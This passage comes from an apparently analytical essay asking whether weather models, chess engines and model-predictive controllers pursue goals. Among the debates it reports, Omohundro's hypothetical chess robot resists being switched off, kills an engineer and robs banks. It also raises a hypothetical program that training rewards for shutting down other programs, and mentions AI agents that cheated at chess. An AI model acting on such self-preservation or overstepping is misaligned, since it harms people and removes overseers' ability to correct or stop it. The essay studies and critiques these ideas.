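Training a system only on forecasts a few hours or days ahead does not guarantee that it will have no stable long-run tendencies. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora to forecast either 6 or 24 hours ahead. As training went on, the models' four-year simulations generally reproduced the seasons more accurately, even though the loss scored only the short forecasts. Seasonal accuracy was only moderately correlated with short-range accuracy, and the researchers regard it as a by-product. The long-run tendency in this case is a realistic climate.

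### Simulations of centuries and daily forecasts

Climate emulators are learned models built for long simulations, usually on coarser grids than weather models use. According to Lehmann and colleagues, ACE2 has run stably for up to 1,000 simulated years. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for large-scale motion with a learned component for smaller processes, has run for 40 simulated years, though only 22 of 37 starting points gave stable runs of that length. Dubey and colleagues limited their NeuralGCM runs to one year because the model became unstable beyond that. These differences are a reason to treat the longest runs as evidence of what is possible rather than typical.

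DLESyM, which simulates the atmosphere and ocean together, has the widest gap between training and use. Its developers trained it on forecasts of a few days. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) started it from 200 dates and ran each simulation for 90 years, which took four hours on 96 processors. About 14 percent of the runs became unstable. The rest produced around 15,000 years of simulated climate, including patterns that take much longer than a few days to unfold, such as El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific.

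Martin and colleagues used this output to train another network that forecasts several weeks ahead in a single step, so its objective horizon is weeks. Its loss rewards matching the simulated weather, as GraphCast's rewards matching the record. Moving the scoring date further ahead therefore added no preference about what the weather should be on that date.

Everyday forecasts cover a much shorter range. In 2025, ECMWF began running its learned model, AIFS, regularly alongside its physics-based model. Lehmann and colleagues detected the first blow-up in AIFS after 16 days, in a measure of air pressure about five kilometres up. That is just past the 15 days over which such models forecast well. For forecasts three to six weeks ahead, Dong and Mengaldo still treated ECMWF's physics-based ensemble as the standard to beat in 2026. The most reliable long-range systems that year were therefore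 partly physics-based and partly learned, and none had preferences about the weather.

### Adding a goal from outside

Researchers can compute how a small change to any input of a neural network would change any number that depends on its output. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's parameters. A researcher can instead keep the parameters fixed and adjust the starting weather until the forecast scores well on some chosen measure.

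Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of GraphCast forecasts so that the forecasts would better match what later happened. They ran a forecast, computed its error against ERA5, traced the error back to the starting state, changed that state slightly and repeated the process, first over two days and then over gradually longer periods. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day error by 86 percent on average. In a subset optimised over 32 days, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days, and at 15 days they were about as accurate as ordinary GraphCast forecasts at five. The method cannot improve real forecasts yet, because it needs to know the future weather to find the right starting state.

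The search also exploited peculiarities of GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting weather to Pangu-Weather, a differently built model, its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. They had first taken GraphCast's long skill as a sign that the atmosphere may be predictable for more than a month, but became less sure after a second study. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting weather alone and made small corrections to GraphCast's parameters. The loss over ten days fell by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the starting weather, so a good fit does not show whether the model or the starting weather was wrong. When they accepted a change to the starting weather only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, the difference between the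 two models' improvements shrank from 64 to 10 percentage points.

The same search can serve a goal about the weather if the measure is changed. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, chose this measure for a region R:

L = average forecast rainfall over the grid points in R

This formula does not include the weather record. It scores a dry forecast better than a wet one regardless of what would really have happened, so unlike GraphCast's loss, it ranks futures.

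Ueyama and colleagues used GenCast to find changes to the weather that would reduce extreme rain. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast over 20 steps. At each step but the last, they nudged the forecast for 12 hours ahead in the direction that would reduce rain in a target area over the following 12 hours. The difference between the nudged forecast and the ordinary one is the intervention, a pattern of changes to temperature and wind. Across 219 extreme rainfall events, the interventions cut the forecast rain in the target area by 31 to 85 percent, depending on the strength of the nudges. One event took about eight seconds to compute.

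Ueyama and colleagues compared their guided method with an attack that searches directly for changes to a forecasting model's input. The attack removed 95 percent of the rain, but it made its largest changes at heights that matter little for such storms, and in two examples the rain vanished without falling anywhere else. The guided method moved rain into neighbouring areas, which is more plausible. Its interventions also reduced the rain considerably in GraphCast in examples from India and Brazil, and partly in one from Japan. The researchers did not test the interventions in a physics-based model or specify a machine that could change the wind over an ocean, as the method requires.

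Dubey and colleagues used JAX-GCM to pursue a goal over years. They warmed the simulated oceans by 4 °C and searched for a pattern of ocean cooling, in five bands of latitude, that would return land temperatures to normal. To check the computed effects of a change in cooling, they altered the cooling and ran the model again. The results agreed well over 7 and 14 days, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.87, but the correlation fell to 0.49 over 28 days. They therefore optimised the cooling for the next eight days, applied it, let the simulated weather move on and optimised again, which is similar to how engineers control machines.

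This procedure removed about 92 percent of the land warming in two-year simulations, and the warming did not return in a three-year run. Each search calculated consequences no more than two weeks ahead, but the simulated climate stayed near its target for years because every search aimed at the same unwarmed climate. A system with a short objective horizon can therefore still produce a lasting outcome if its target stays the same. People who hope to make AI systems safe by scoring them only on immediate results have to check the cumulative effect of those results.

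The choice of target also mattered. When Dubey and colleagues scored only the average temperature over land, the search concentrated the cooling on the equator and dried out the tropical rain belt. When they also scored how temperature varied from place to place, the search spread the cooling out, and rainfall returned almost to normal even though it was not part of the score. Both versions met the temperature target, and the simulator computed their effects equally well.

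JAX-GCM contains no learned parts, so adding a goal in this way does not require machine learning. It does not require tracing effects backwards either. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) treats a physics-based model as a function that takes the present weather and an intervention and returns the next state, wₜ₊₁ = f(wₜ, uₜ). Black-box methods run the model with different interventions and compare the results.

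In all these systems the goal lies in the measure that the researchers chose, which a search applies to the model. By the intervention test, the combination of model, measure and search pursues an outcome. If cooling the equator had warmed the land, Dubey and colleagues' search would have picked other amplitudes, while the model alone does not pick amplitudes. People can give the larger system a goal without retraining the model, so a developer who releases a predictor without goals cannot assume it will be used without one once others can build a search around it. The model's errors also affect the search's results, so the further a plan departs from the weather in the records, the less reason there is to expect it to work outside the simulation.

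### What the atmosphere's state leaves out

None of GraphCast's 83 numbers per grid point represents people, newspapers, power stations or computers. The version of DLESyM that Martin and colleagues used has nine quantities, all physical. Neither model can represent a flood warning, so neither can compute a warning's effects. People react to forecasts, but leaving the coast does not change a storm's course, so a weather model can be accurate without accounting for the effects of its own forecasts.

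The ERA5 archive is also independent of the network trained on it, because it fills the gaps between observations with a physics-based model. Vonich and Hakim point out that errors in such a model can enter the reconstructed weather where observations are sparse. If a forecasting centre instead filled the gaps with its own learned model and then retrained that model on the result, the network's output would become part of its own target in poorly observed regions, as in S2S-JEPA. Training could then reward the network for matching its own output. The centre could prevent this by training on observations alone in those regions.

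Learned weather models show that training can produce a network that simulates the climate for centuries without pursuing any outcome in it. This counts against the view that a system able to look that far ahead must have goals, at least when its only task is to predict. The evidence that these models lack goals comes mainly from their training, in which the data were fixed, the loss favoured no kind of weather and the network had no actions to choose from. Researchers have found learned look-ahead inside game-playing networks, but those networks choose moves. Inspecting GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters would provide a separate kind of evidence.

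Weather models do not show that the property would hold if the state included more than weather. A weather model extended to predict electricity demand would have to include the households that use the electricity. If a grid operator published the demand forecasts and households responded to a predicted shortage by using less, demand would depend on the forecast. The term dx/dθ, which is zero for the weather of 1987, would then be nonzero for next winter's demand.

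## Chess and Go engines

A chess engine, unlike a weather model, changes the position it models with each move, which it picks by calculating what would follow. Writers on AI safety have cited engines both as machines that look far ahead without having goals and as proof that a machine can pursue one goal over a long time. The same program can support both arguments because of how it chooses moves.

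### Choosing a move by looking ahead

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) divided a chess program into ten routines. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, most early chess programs drew on this paper. Eight of Shannon's routines contain the rules and together form a hand-written world model. They list the moves that each kind of piece can make, discard the illegal ones and work out the position that results from a move.

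A ninth routine gives each position a score, and the tenth uses the scores to choose a move. Without these two, the machine still has an exact model of chess but no aim, and it can play legally by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy, usually checkmated it within four or five moves, and wrote of its "utter purposelessness".

A chess program can't in practice calculate every game to its end. A typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side, which makes roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. The program therefore stops after a few moves and scores the position it has reached with an evaluation function. Shannon's example counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. It then subtracts the opponent's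 total, calculated the same way. If White has an extra rook, Black has two extra pawns and White has five more legal moves, White's score is 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. The king counts 200, so no other gain can outweigh checkmate.

Minimax search combines these scores, assuming the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. Suppose an engine looks ahead two half-moves, its own move and the opponent's reply. It can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The table gives scores for the four resulting positions from the engine's side, using one evaluation function that mostly counts pieces and another that gives more weight to threats against the enemy king.

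| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Score when counting pieces | Score when favouring attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ | +3 | +2 |
| A | a₂ | −5 | +4 |
| B | b₁ | +1 | −1 |
| B | b₂ | +0.5 | +3 |

The engine that counts pieces values A at −5, because the opponent would reply with a₂, and B at +0.5, so it plays B. The engine that favours attack values A at +2 and B at −1, so it plays A. Both engines use the same rules and reach the same four positions, so they have the same model of the game and differ only in their aims. Shannon pointed out that a programmer can change a machine's style of play by altering a few coefficients.

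### Faster search and the 2016 Stockfish

Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this work without changing the value of the best move. Suppose the piece-counting engine has already found that B is worth +0.5. It then considers A and first examines the reply a₂, which leads to −5. A is worth at most −5, so the engine can reject it without scoring a₁. If it had examined a₁ first, it would have had to score both.

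The saving therefore depends on examining strong moves early. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives the limit. If each position has w moves and the program searches d half-moves ahead, where d is even, the full tree has w^d final positions, but the program can prove the value of the best move by scoring as few as 2w^(d/2) − 1 of them. For w = 30 and d = 6, that is 53,999 of 729 million positions. Strong programs come close to this limit because the first move they examine is the best one in more than 90 percent of positions.

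*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of Stockfish that won a major computer championship in 2016. It scored positions with a weighted sum of hand-made features, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It searched promising lines more deeply than others and examined about 70 million positions a second. Later versions score positions with a small neural network but use the same kind of search.

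### The horizon effect

A search of limited depth takes no direct account of anything beyond that depth. Programmers call the resulting mistakes the horizon effect. For example, an engine that searches six half-moves ahead may have a trapped bishop that the opponent can capture on the sixth. If the engine first gives up a pawn to make a threat that the opponent must answer, the capture moves to the eighth half-move, outside the search. The engine now calculates a loss of one point instead of three, so it gives up the pawn. It may then sacrifice another pawn to delay the capture again, but it still loses the bishop.

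Shannon noticed that if a search stops just after White captures a queen, White seems to be a queen ahead, even if Black will capture White's queen on the next move. He proposed scoring only quiet positions, in which no exchange is under way. Stockfish runs a short extra search to reach such positions.

Chess engines still misjudge some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an online essay, describes a fortress, a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences. Even a beginner can tell that the game will be a draw. Stockfish rated White as clearly winning until its search reached the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the essay, Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, does no better. One commenter explained that Stockfish's developers test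 every change in a series of games, and that because fortresses are rare, detecting them had not added enough strength to justify more complicated code.

In the fortress, the engine keeps choosing moves that preserve a high score, although none of them leads to a win, which suggests that it pursues the score. The developers want wins, but the search maximises the score, and these aims differ wherever the evaluation function is wrong. Searching for the highest score also tends to find the evaluation's mistakes. If ten moves are equally good but their scores contain random errors, the engine will pick the one that the evaluation overrates most. Similarly, when researchers searched for starting weather conditions that would improve GraphCast's forecasts, they found conditions that worked better for GraphCast than for a differently built model. Plaat writes that deeper searches by game engines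 can in theory enlarge errors in the evaluation, though this rarely happens in practice.

### Values learned from final results

Silver and colleagues replaced the hand-made evaluation with a neural network in AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a value v between −1 and +1. The value estimates the final result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero began with random play and learned chess from 44 million games against itself. Training lowered this loss:

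l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is a squared error like GraphCast's, so a value of 0.4 for a player who went on to win adds 0.36 to the loss. In the second term, π is the share of the search that went to each move, so training makes the network propose the moves that its search explored most. The last term penalises large parameters θ, with weight c.

AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves with a high value, a high probability and few visits so far. At the end of each line, the network scores the new position, and the program averages this score into the value of every move that led there. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 of these simulations per move, then picks a move at random, with a higher chance for moves the search visited more often. In matches it always plays the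 most visited move.

The search also picks the opponent's replies by how good they are for the opponent, so on the small tree above, most of its visits go to a₂. If nine visits in ten go there, A's average piece-counting score is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 3 = −4.2, close to the minimax value of −5. Equal visits to both replies would give (3 − 5)/2 = −1. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets errors in the network's scores cancel out, while minimax passes the largest errors up the tree. In 100 games against Stockfish at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second.

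The network's value output is by itself a predictor, because its training loss, like a weather model's, rewards accuracy rather than any particular result. The preference for winning comes from the search, which compares values and picks moves with high ones. If a commentator used the same network only to report which side stands better, it would not be pursuing any outcome. The network becomes part of a goal-directed system when people combine it with a search, as a weather model would.

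Unlike a weather archive, AlphaZero's training data come from the program's own games, so they change as its play improves. Training still treats each recorded result as fixed, so it does not directly adjust the parameters to make games easier to predict.

AlphaZero's search simulated moves using perfect knowledge of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduces MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead. MuZero converts the board or screen into an internal state, from which it predicts the quantities needed for planning. According to the paper, the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

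This makes Shannon's separation of rules from aims less clean. His eight rule routines would work equally well in an engine that tried to lose, but a model trained for winning may leave out details that another aim would require. A developer who wanted a different aim might therefore have to retrain the model, whereas changing four numbers was enough in the two-move tree.

### Pursuing a win inside the game

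Within the game, an engine fully meets the definition of pursuing an outcome. The piece-counting engine plays B because of the positions B would lead to, and it would have played A if those positions had scored worse than the ones A would lead to.

The test of whether a system adapts when the effects of its outputs change gives the same answer. If a programmer added passing to Stockfish's rules, as in a chess variant Shannon considered, the search would treat it as one more legal move, and the engine would pass whenever that led to the best score. A weather model with fixed parameters, by contrast, would return the same forecasts even if their effects changed. But if tournament organisers allowed passing and nobody edited the program, the engine would never pass, because it adapts only to changes that are included in its world model.

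An engine can pursue a win over a hundred moves without storing a plan. It recalculates at every move, and its play stays consistent because it uses the same evaluation each time. The simulated cooling of the oceans worked similarly. A new search ran every eight days, but the target stayed the same.

Chess and Go engines show that a system can choose its outputs for their distant results while those results lie entirely inside a closed world, in this case the game. Unlike engines, weather models compute the distant future without comparing outcomes at all.

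Engines look ahead by a number of moves, which has little to do with time. AlphaZero's network takes in the last eight positions, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters, but not the date. In a game played by post, the final position might be a year away, but the engine would calculate exactly as it does in a game that lasts an hour, and looking that far ahead would give it no information about the coming year.

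### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot wins no more games if somebody unplugs it, so if it compares futures by expected utility, it will choose actions that keep it running. If an engineer keeps trying to unplug it, killing the engineer may have the highest expected utility, since nothing in the utility function counts against murder. The robot could also use money for chess books and tutors, which gives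 it a reason to rob banks.

Omohundro later put the argument as a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If a system's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off would mean playing none, it should try to stay on. He reports that opponents called this anthropomorphic or said it applied only to evolved or emotional systems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Omohundro welcomed their formal model as a good start.

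The conditional is hard to fault, but Stockfish does not meet its conditions. The goal has to extend to future games, while Stockfish's evaluation scores positions in the current game only. The system also has to represent being turned off, which Stockfish's search tree does not do. Finally, it needs an action that could keep it on, and Stockfish can only choose chess moves. The essay on fortresses puts its rating at 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, but playing strength doesn't help it meet any of these conditions.

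Omohundro's broader statements cover more systems than the conditional does. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal. He predicts that almost every "sufficiently powerful" AI system will converge on a similar design through learning and self-improvement, and he includes every system discussed at the conference. On his definition, a chess engine counts as intelligent only if naming a move is an action in the world. Stockfish also does not rewrite its own code; its developers rewrite it and keep the changes that pass their test games.

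The talk also describes a robot that keeps a count of its wins in its own memory. If its utility function rewards a high count, the robot can raise the count directly without playing. Omohundro's remedy is to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, which removes the incentive to tamper but gives the robot a reason to resist being turned off. An engine has neither kind of goal. It scores positions that it has calculated, and it can reach a higher score only by choosing a different move. It cannot tamper with a count of wins, and its score does not depend on how many games anyone plays.

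### Broersen's reply

Jan Broersen replied to Omohundro in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University. He first says that chess programs have no goals of their own, and that the goals belong to the people who define the space of possible games and the procedure for searching it. His case doesn't depend on this, though, and he grants for the sake of argument that it can be useful to describe a program as having goals.

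His main objection is that such goals have no meaning outside the search space people defined them for. A program that scores chess positions assigns no score to robbing a bank. In his view, it is a contradiction to suggest that it would start doing so if given enough computing power.

The arithmetic of search supports his point about computing power. With 30 moves in each position and ideal alpha-beta pruning, a thousand times more computing power lets an engine search only about four half-moves deeper. The engine models further ahead, but it still models only chess positions.

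His phrase "by definition" is less secure for programs that learn. Training scores a network on the results of real games, which run on a real computer, and some of those results might depend on things the network does not represent. Suppose that certain positions made a program use so much memory that the operating system shut down other programs, and that the freed memory allowed a deeper search. The program would win more of the games that reached those positions, so training would favour the moves that led to them. The network would then regularly cause other programs to shut down without representing them. This case is hypothetical, and AlphaZero's training would have left little room for it because each search had a fixed budget of 800 simulations. It shows that training can respond to effects outside the search space even when the trained program has no aim there.

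Broersen considers the objection that developers might widen the search space to include tactics outside chess. He answers that this assumes what Omohundro set out to prove, since nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants learns chess and then kills its opponent. He thereby concedes the case that matters most for general systems, because a system trained on a large part of the internet starts with a range of concepts closer to the drone's than to Stockfish's, without anyone widening it on purpose. Broersen doubts that a most general search space makes sense or that anyone could manage one, but he doesn't show that a system needs one for its concepts to include computers and people.

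### Are engines safe because they have no goals?

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on an AI safety forum, disputes the description of chess engines as trying to win. It notes that a finished chess bot receives no reward for winning, does not react when an opponent makes illegal moves, does not look for more games to win and does not bait weak opponents into mistakes. The post accepts that the bot optimises something like winning among valid chess moves, but argues that many utility functions agree with "win" on those moves and only a few of them would still look like trying to win in the real world. Training on chess cannot favour those few, and would tend to work against them because any part of the network that dealt with the real world would be unavailable for chess.

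The lack of a reward after training is weak evidence that an engine doesn't pursue outcomes. A search needs only its evaluation function to select moves by their consequences, and Stockfish does this without ever having received a reward. A minimax engine doesn't set traps because it assumes the opponent will make the strongest reply. In the two-move tree, a person playing a beginner might try A in the hope of +3, while the piece-counting engine plays B. The engine still pursues a good result, but it plays every opponent as if they were perfect.

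When a system has only ever chosen among chess moves, its record fits an aim of winning the current game, winning many games, or raising a number that usually goes with winning, and it is impossible to tell from the record alone which aim is the right one. A mouse's runs to a piece of cheese are ambiguous in the same way. Omohundro's chess robot has the aim of winning many games, but an engine's design and training give no reason to attribute that aim to it rather than one of the others.

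In the comments, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, disagreed about why engines are safe. They argued that engines do pursue goals, but are safe because they are not very general and have very few possible actions. In their view, people can list every output of an engine in advance and check that none could cause a disaster, but a general system has too many possible outputs for this.

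A chess engine's safety depends on what its move selection responds to as well as on how many outputs it has. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 encoded moves, few enough to print, while a language model that picks each piece of text from 50,000 options can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of a hundred pieces. But a chess player who chooses among 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns also has about 10⁵⁹ possible sequences, which nobody could check. People don't worry that an engine might spell out a message to its operator through its moves, because nothing in its design selects moves for their effect on operators. Even a short list of outputs needs a careful check, because one of a controller's two outputs could open a dam.

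Later in the exchange, the poster moved toward a similar view, proposing that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of outputs. On this view, developers could train a language model to play chess well without giving it a desire to win, because the training would not reward that desire.

The MIRI staff member also cited engines in response to people who claim that AI systems will never pursue goals robustly over long periods. Engines seem to pursue the single goal of winning throughout even very long chess games. The staff member argued that if a machine can do this at a superhuman level in a game with n variables, machines could plausibly do it eventually with 2n, 100n or 10⁸⁰ variables.

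The example works as a reply to "never", but it has the same weakness as the argument that weather models make goal-free general systems likely. Both assume that a property found in a closed world will persist in an open one. Engines are robust against strong play, the only kind of difficulty their model contains. They don't face broken equipment, rule changes or opponents who can interfere with their calculations. The fortress shows that they can drift even within the game, when their evaluation handles a position poorly.

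### An overturned board and an illegal move

The engine receives each move from a person or another program, so if somebody knocks the board off the table during a game, its copy of the position does not change and it waits for the next move as before. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, the software around the engine may reject the move. If the operator enters the resulting position anyway, the engine evaluates it like any other and replies. Its reply is still legal, because AlphaZero sets the probability of its own illegal moves to zero and Shannon's program removes them from its list.

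Engines resign when they are set to. In matches between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues set Stockfish to resign if its score stayed at nine pawns down for ten consecutive moves, and AlphaZero to resign if its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 percent. A system that wanted to win in Soares's behavioural sense, by overcoming many kinds of obstacles, might keep playing past such a limit in case the other computer crashed.

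This behaviour contradicts any claim that a strong chess program will defend its game in the world, but not Omohundro's conditional, since an engine does not meet its conditions. Broersen's account and the post both predict the behaviour. It also fits the MIRI staff member's view, because an engine that cared about the physical board would still have no output that could pick it up. The test cannot distinguish these explanations for AlphaZero, because the network receives the same input whether the board is standing or on the floor, and so responds the same way in both cases whatever its aims.

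Only the list of moves keeps Shannon's chess program from attacking its opponent's computer, since no value in the program counts against an attack. Suppose a programmer added the move "switch off the opponent's computer" and a rule that the opponent then makes no further moves. The search would treat this move like any other. It would find that the program could then capture every piece unopposed, and it would choose the new move almost every time, even though the evaluation function had not changed.

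This supports the MIRI staff member's claim that engines pursue goals and are harmless for other reasons, as well as Omohundro's point that a simple chess goal includes no reason to avoid harm. But someone had to add the new action and write its rule. If a programmer added the same output to a finished AlphaZero network, its probability would be arbitrary, because training never adjusted it. An engine pursues its aim through whatever its model and list of actions contain, and people control both. General AI agents with access to a computer's files can take many more actions, and some have cheated at chess.

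The exchange under *Chess bots do not have goals* also discussed theorem provers, which fall between chess engines and general systems. Both sides agreed that such provers can be safe. The MIRI staff member guessed that most would be, even under strong optimisation, but warned that some ways of building one might generalise dangerously. The poster hoped that a prover could help solve the problem of giving more general AI systems the right aims. A prover that searches only over formal steps has a world as closed as Stockfish's, made of axioms, rules of logic and a statement to prove. Unlike chess moves, its results could be valuable far outside that world. It could work only on formal statements, so people would first have to decide which statement captures a question about a power grid or a vaccine.

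## Model-predictive controllers

A model-predictive controller measures a real machine and changes its settings, so unlike a chess engine, it selects for outcomes in the physical world. This makes it the hardest of the narrow systems that look ahead to describe as having no goals.

### Plan, act once, plan again

The controller measures the current state, such as the temperature of a chemical reactor. A model predicts how that state would change over the next N steps under a possible sequence of actions, and an optimisation program searches for the sequence that minimises a cost function over those steps. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the state again and makes a new plan. The planning window moves forward one step each time, so the method is also called receding-horizon control. Replanning corrects for errors in the model. If a pump delivers less coolant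 than the model predicted, the next measurement shows a hotter reactor and the next plan starts from that temperature.

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a textbook, write the cost of a plan as

V = Σ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) + V_f(x_N), summed over k = 0 to N − 1

Here xₖ is the state at step k and uₖ is the action. The stage cost ℓ usually penalizes distance from a target and effort. The terminal cost V_f assigns a cost to the state at the end of the window, much as a chess engine's evaluation function scores a position. An ideal controller would sum costs over an infinite horizon, but that is intractable for most systems, so designers use a finite window and let the terminal cost approximate the costs beyond it.

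Designers also set limits. A valve can't open beyond 100%, so the program rejects any plan that requires it to. Limits on the state, such as a maximum temperature, are often desirable rather than essential, and a disturbance may make them impossible to meet. Designers therefore tend to let the controller exceed these limits but penalize plans that do.

### Two steps of foresight or three

Suppose x is the number of degrees by which a reactor exceeds its target. The hotter the mixture, the faster it reacts, so the excess grows by a fifth every minute unless the controller cools it:

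next x = 1.2x + u

A negative u is cooling. Each step costs x² + 10u², and there is no terminal cost.

With N = 1, the only state in the objective is the current excess, which no action can change. Since the objective penalises action, the controller does nothing, and the excess grows by a factor of 1.2 each step. With N = 2, the objective also includes the next state, so the controller minimises 10u² + (1.2x + u)². The minimum is at u = −1.2x/11, or about −0.11x, and the excess grows by a factor of about 1.09 each step.

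For a longer window, the controller repeats this calculation backwards from the last step. If Pₙ is the cost of the best n-step plan from an excess of one degree, then P₀ = 0 and Pₙ₊₁ = 1 + 14.4Pₙ/(10 + Pₙ). A controller with a window of n + 1 steps multiplies the excess by 12/(10 + Pₙ) each minute.

| Window N | Excess multiplied each minute by | Excess after ten minutes, starting from 10 degrees |
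|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 61.9 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.3 |

The controller lets the temperature drift away if it plans only two steps ahead, but holds it if it plans three. With three steps, it would hold the temperature for years, although it never plans more than three minutes ahead.

The best unlimited plan from an excess of x has a total cost of 6.86x². If the engineer makes this the terminal cost, a controller with N = 1 multiplies the excess by 0.71, just as the unlimited controller does. Its model runs only one minute ahead, but its choices minimize cost over the whole future, so the window length doesn't show how far ahead the objective extends.

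A short window can also make a stable system unstable. The engineer Rudolf Kalman warned in 1960 that an optimal controller is not necessarily stable. Rawlings and his co-authors illustrate this with a system whose deviations die out without control. A controller with N = 5 multiplies the deviations by 1.307 at each step, so they grow. With N = 7 the factor is 0.989, so they shrink very slowly, and with an unlimited window it is 0.664. *Constrained model predictive control* (Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) treats stability and optimality together for systems with limits on their states and actions.

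### Cooling a data centre

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for the air on a Google server floor, where dozens of units blow air over pipes of chilled water. The controller set each unit's fan speed and water valve. Its state consisted of the air temperatures and pressures around the servers, and its objective penalized departures from their targets as well as fan and valve use. The controller treated server power and the temperature of the incoming water as disturbances, which are conditions that affect the floor but that the controller can't change.

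The program made a new plan every 30 seconds by adjusting about 1,200 numbers, two for each unit at each step. With 60 units, each plan would cover ten steps, or five minutes.

The controller learned a linear model in three hours by varying fans and valves at random within a safe range. Lazic and colleagues also trained a model on a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data, but running the floor with it cost slightly more. They suggest this was because the old controllers kept the cooled air at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model could learn that regularity instead of the effect of opening a valve. A model can thus predict a system well under its usual controls but poorly when it is controlled differently.

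After the researchers excluded readings far from the targets, the new controller's cost function averaged 116.7 over one day, against 142.2 for the old controllers over a week. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites this as a rigorously documented cost reduction of 17.9 percent. However, the controller minimises this function, not the company's bills, and the function overstated the savings on those bills. In money, the new controller cost 94 percent as much to run as the old ones, and a version that directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers cost 90.7 percent as much. The old controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

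### Heating a house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested a controller with a longer window in an occupied house in Indiana. It planned the next 24 hours in one-hour steps, using forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine, and sent a target temperature to the heat pump's thermostat. Its model was one equation:

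C dT/dt = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + Q_c + Q_e

The indoor temperature T moves towards the temperature of the house's walls and contents, T_m, and towards the outdoor temperature, T_out. The resistances R set how fast heat flows, and C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. Q_c is the heat from the heating system, and Q_e is the heat from all other sources, including sunlight, appliances and the occupants.

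The controller's cost function added the price of electricity, a penalty for each degree the temperature departed from the occupants' schedule, and a charge for the day's peak power use. Electricity companies may bill for the highest peak of the month, so the researchers scaled down a monthly charge, which let the controller account for it while planning only one day ahead.

With model-predictive control, the heat pump used 18.1 percent less energy than with an ordinary schedule, after adjustment for the weather. With only 23 days of data, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.4 to 30.9 percent. Some of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, at an average of 19.1 °C instead of 19.9 °C. When Mulayim and colleagues also adjusted for indoor temperature, the saving was 11.3 percent.

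The second controller used reinforcement learning to adjust its own cost weights each day. It saved 20.9 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the first controller's savings, but the occupants reported discomfort three times. Two of the reports came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had set for the night. The controllers received temperatures, power readings and forecasts but not the reports, so a cold occupant could affect them only by changing the schedule or the temperature of the house.

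In more recent work, occupants can also set a budget for discomfort. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) reports three six-day runs in an occupied home with a budget for average discomfort, measured in degrees multiplied by hours. The average covers the whole run, so a cold day leaves less room for discomfort later. Two runs ended close to their budgets. In the third, mild weather kept discomfort from building up even though the heating had almost stopped. The runs had different weather, so they don't show how much energy the budgets save.

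### Pursuit within bounds

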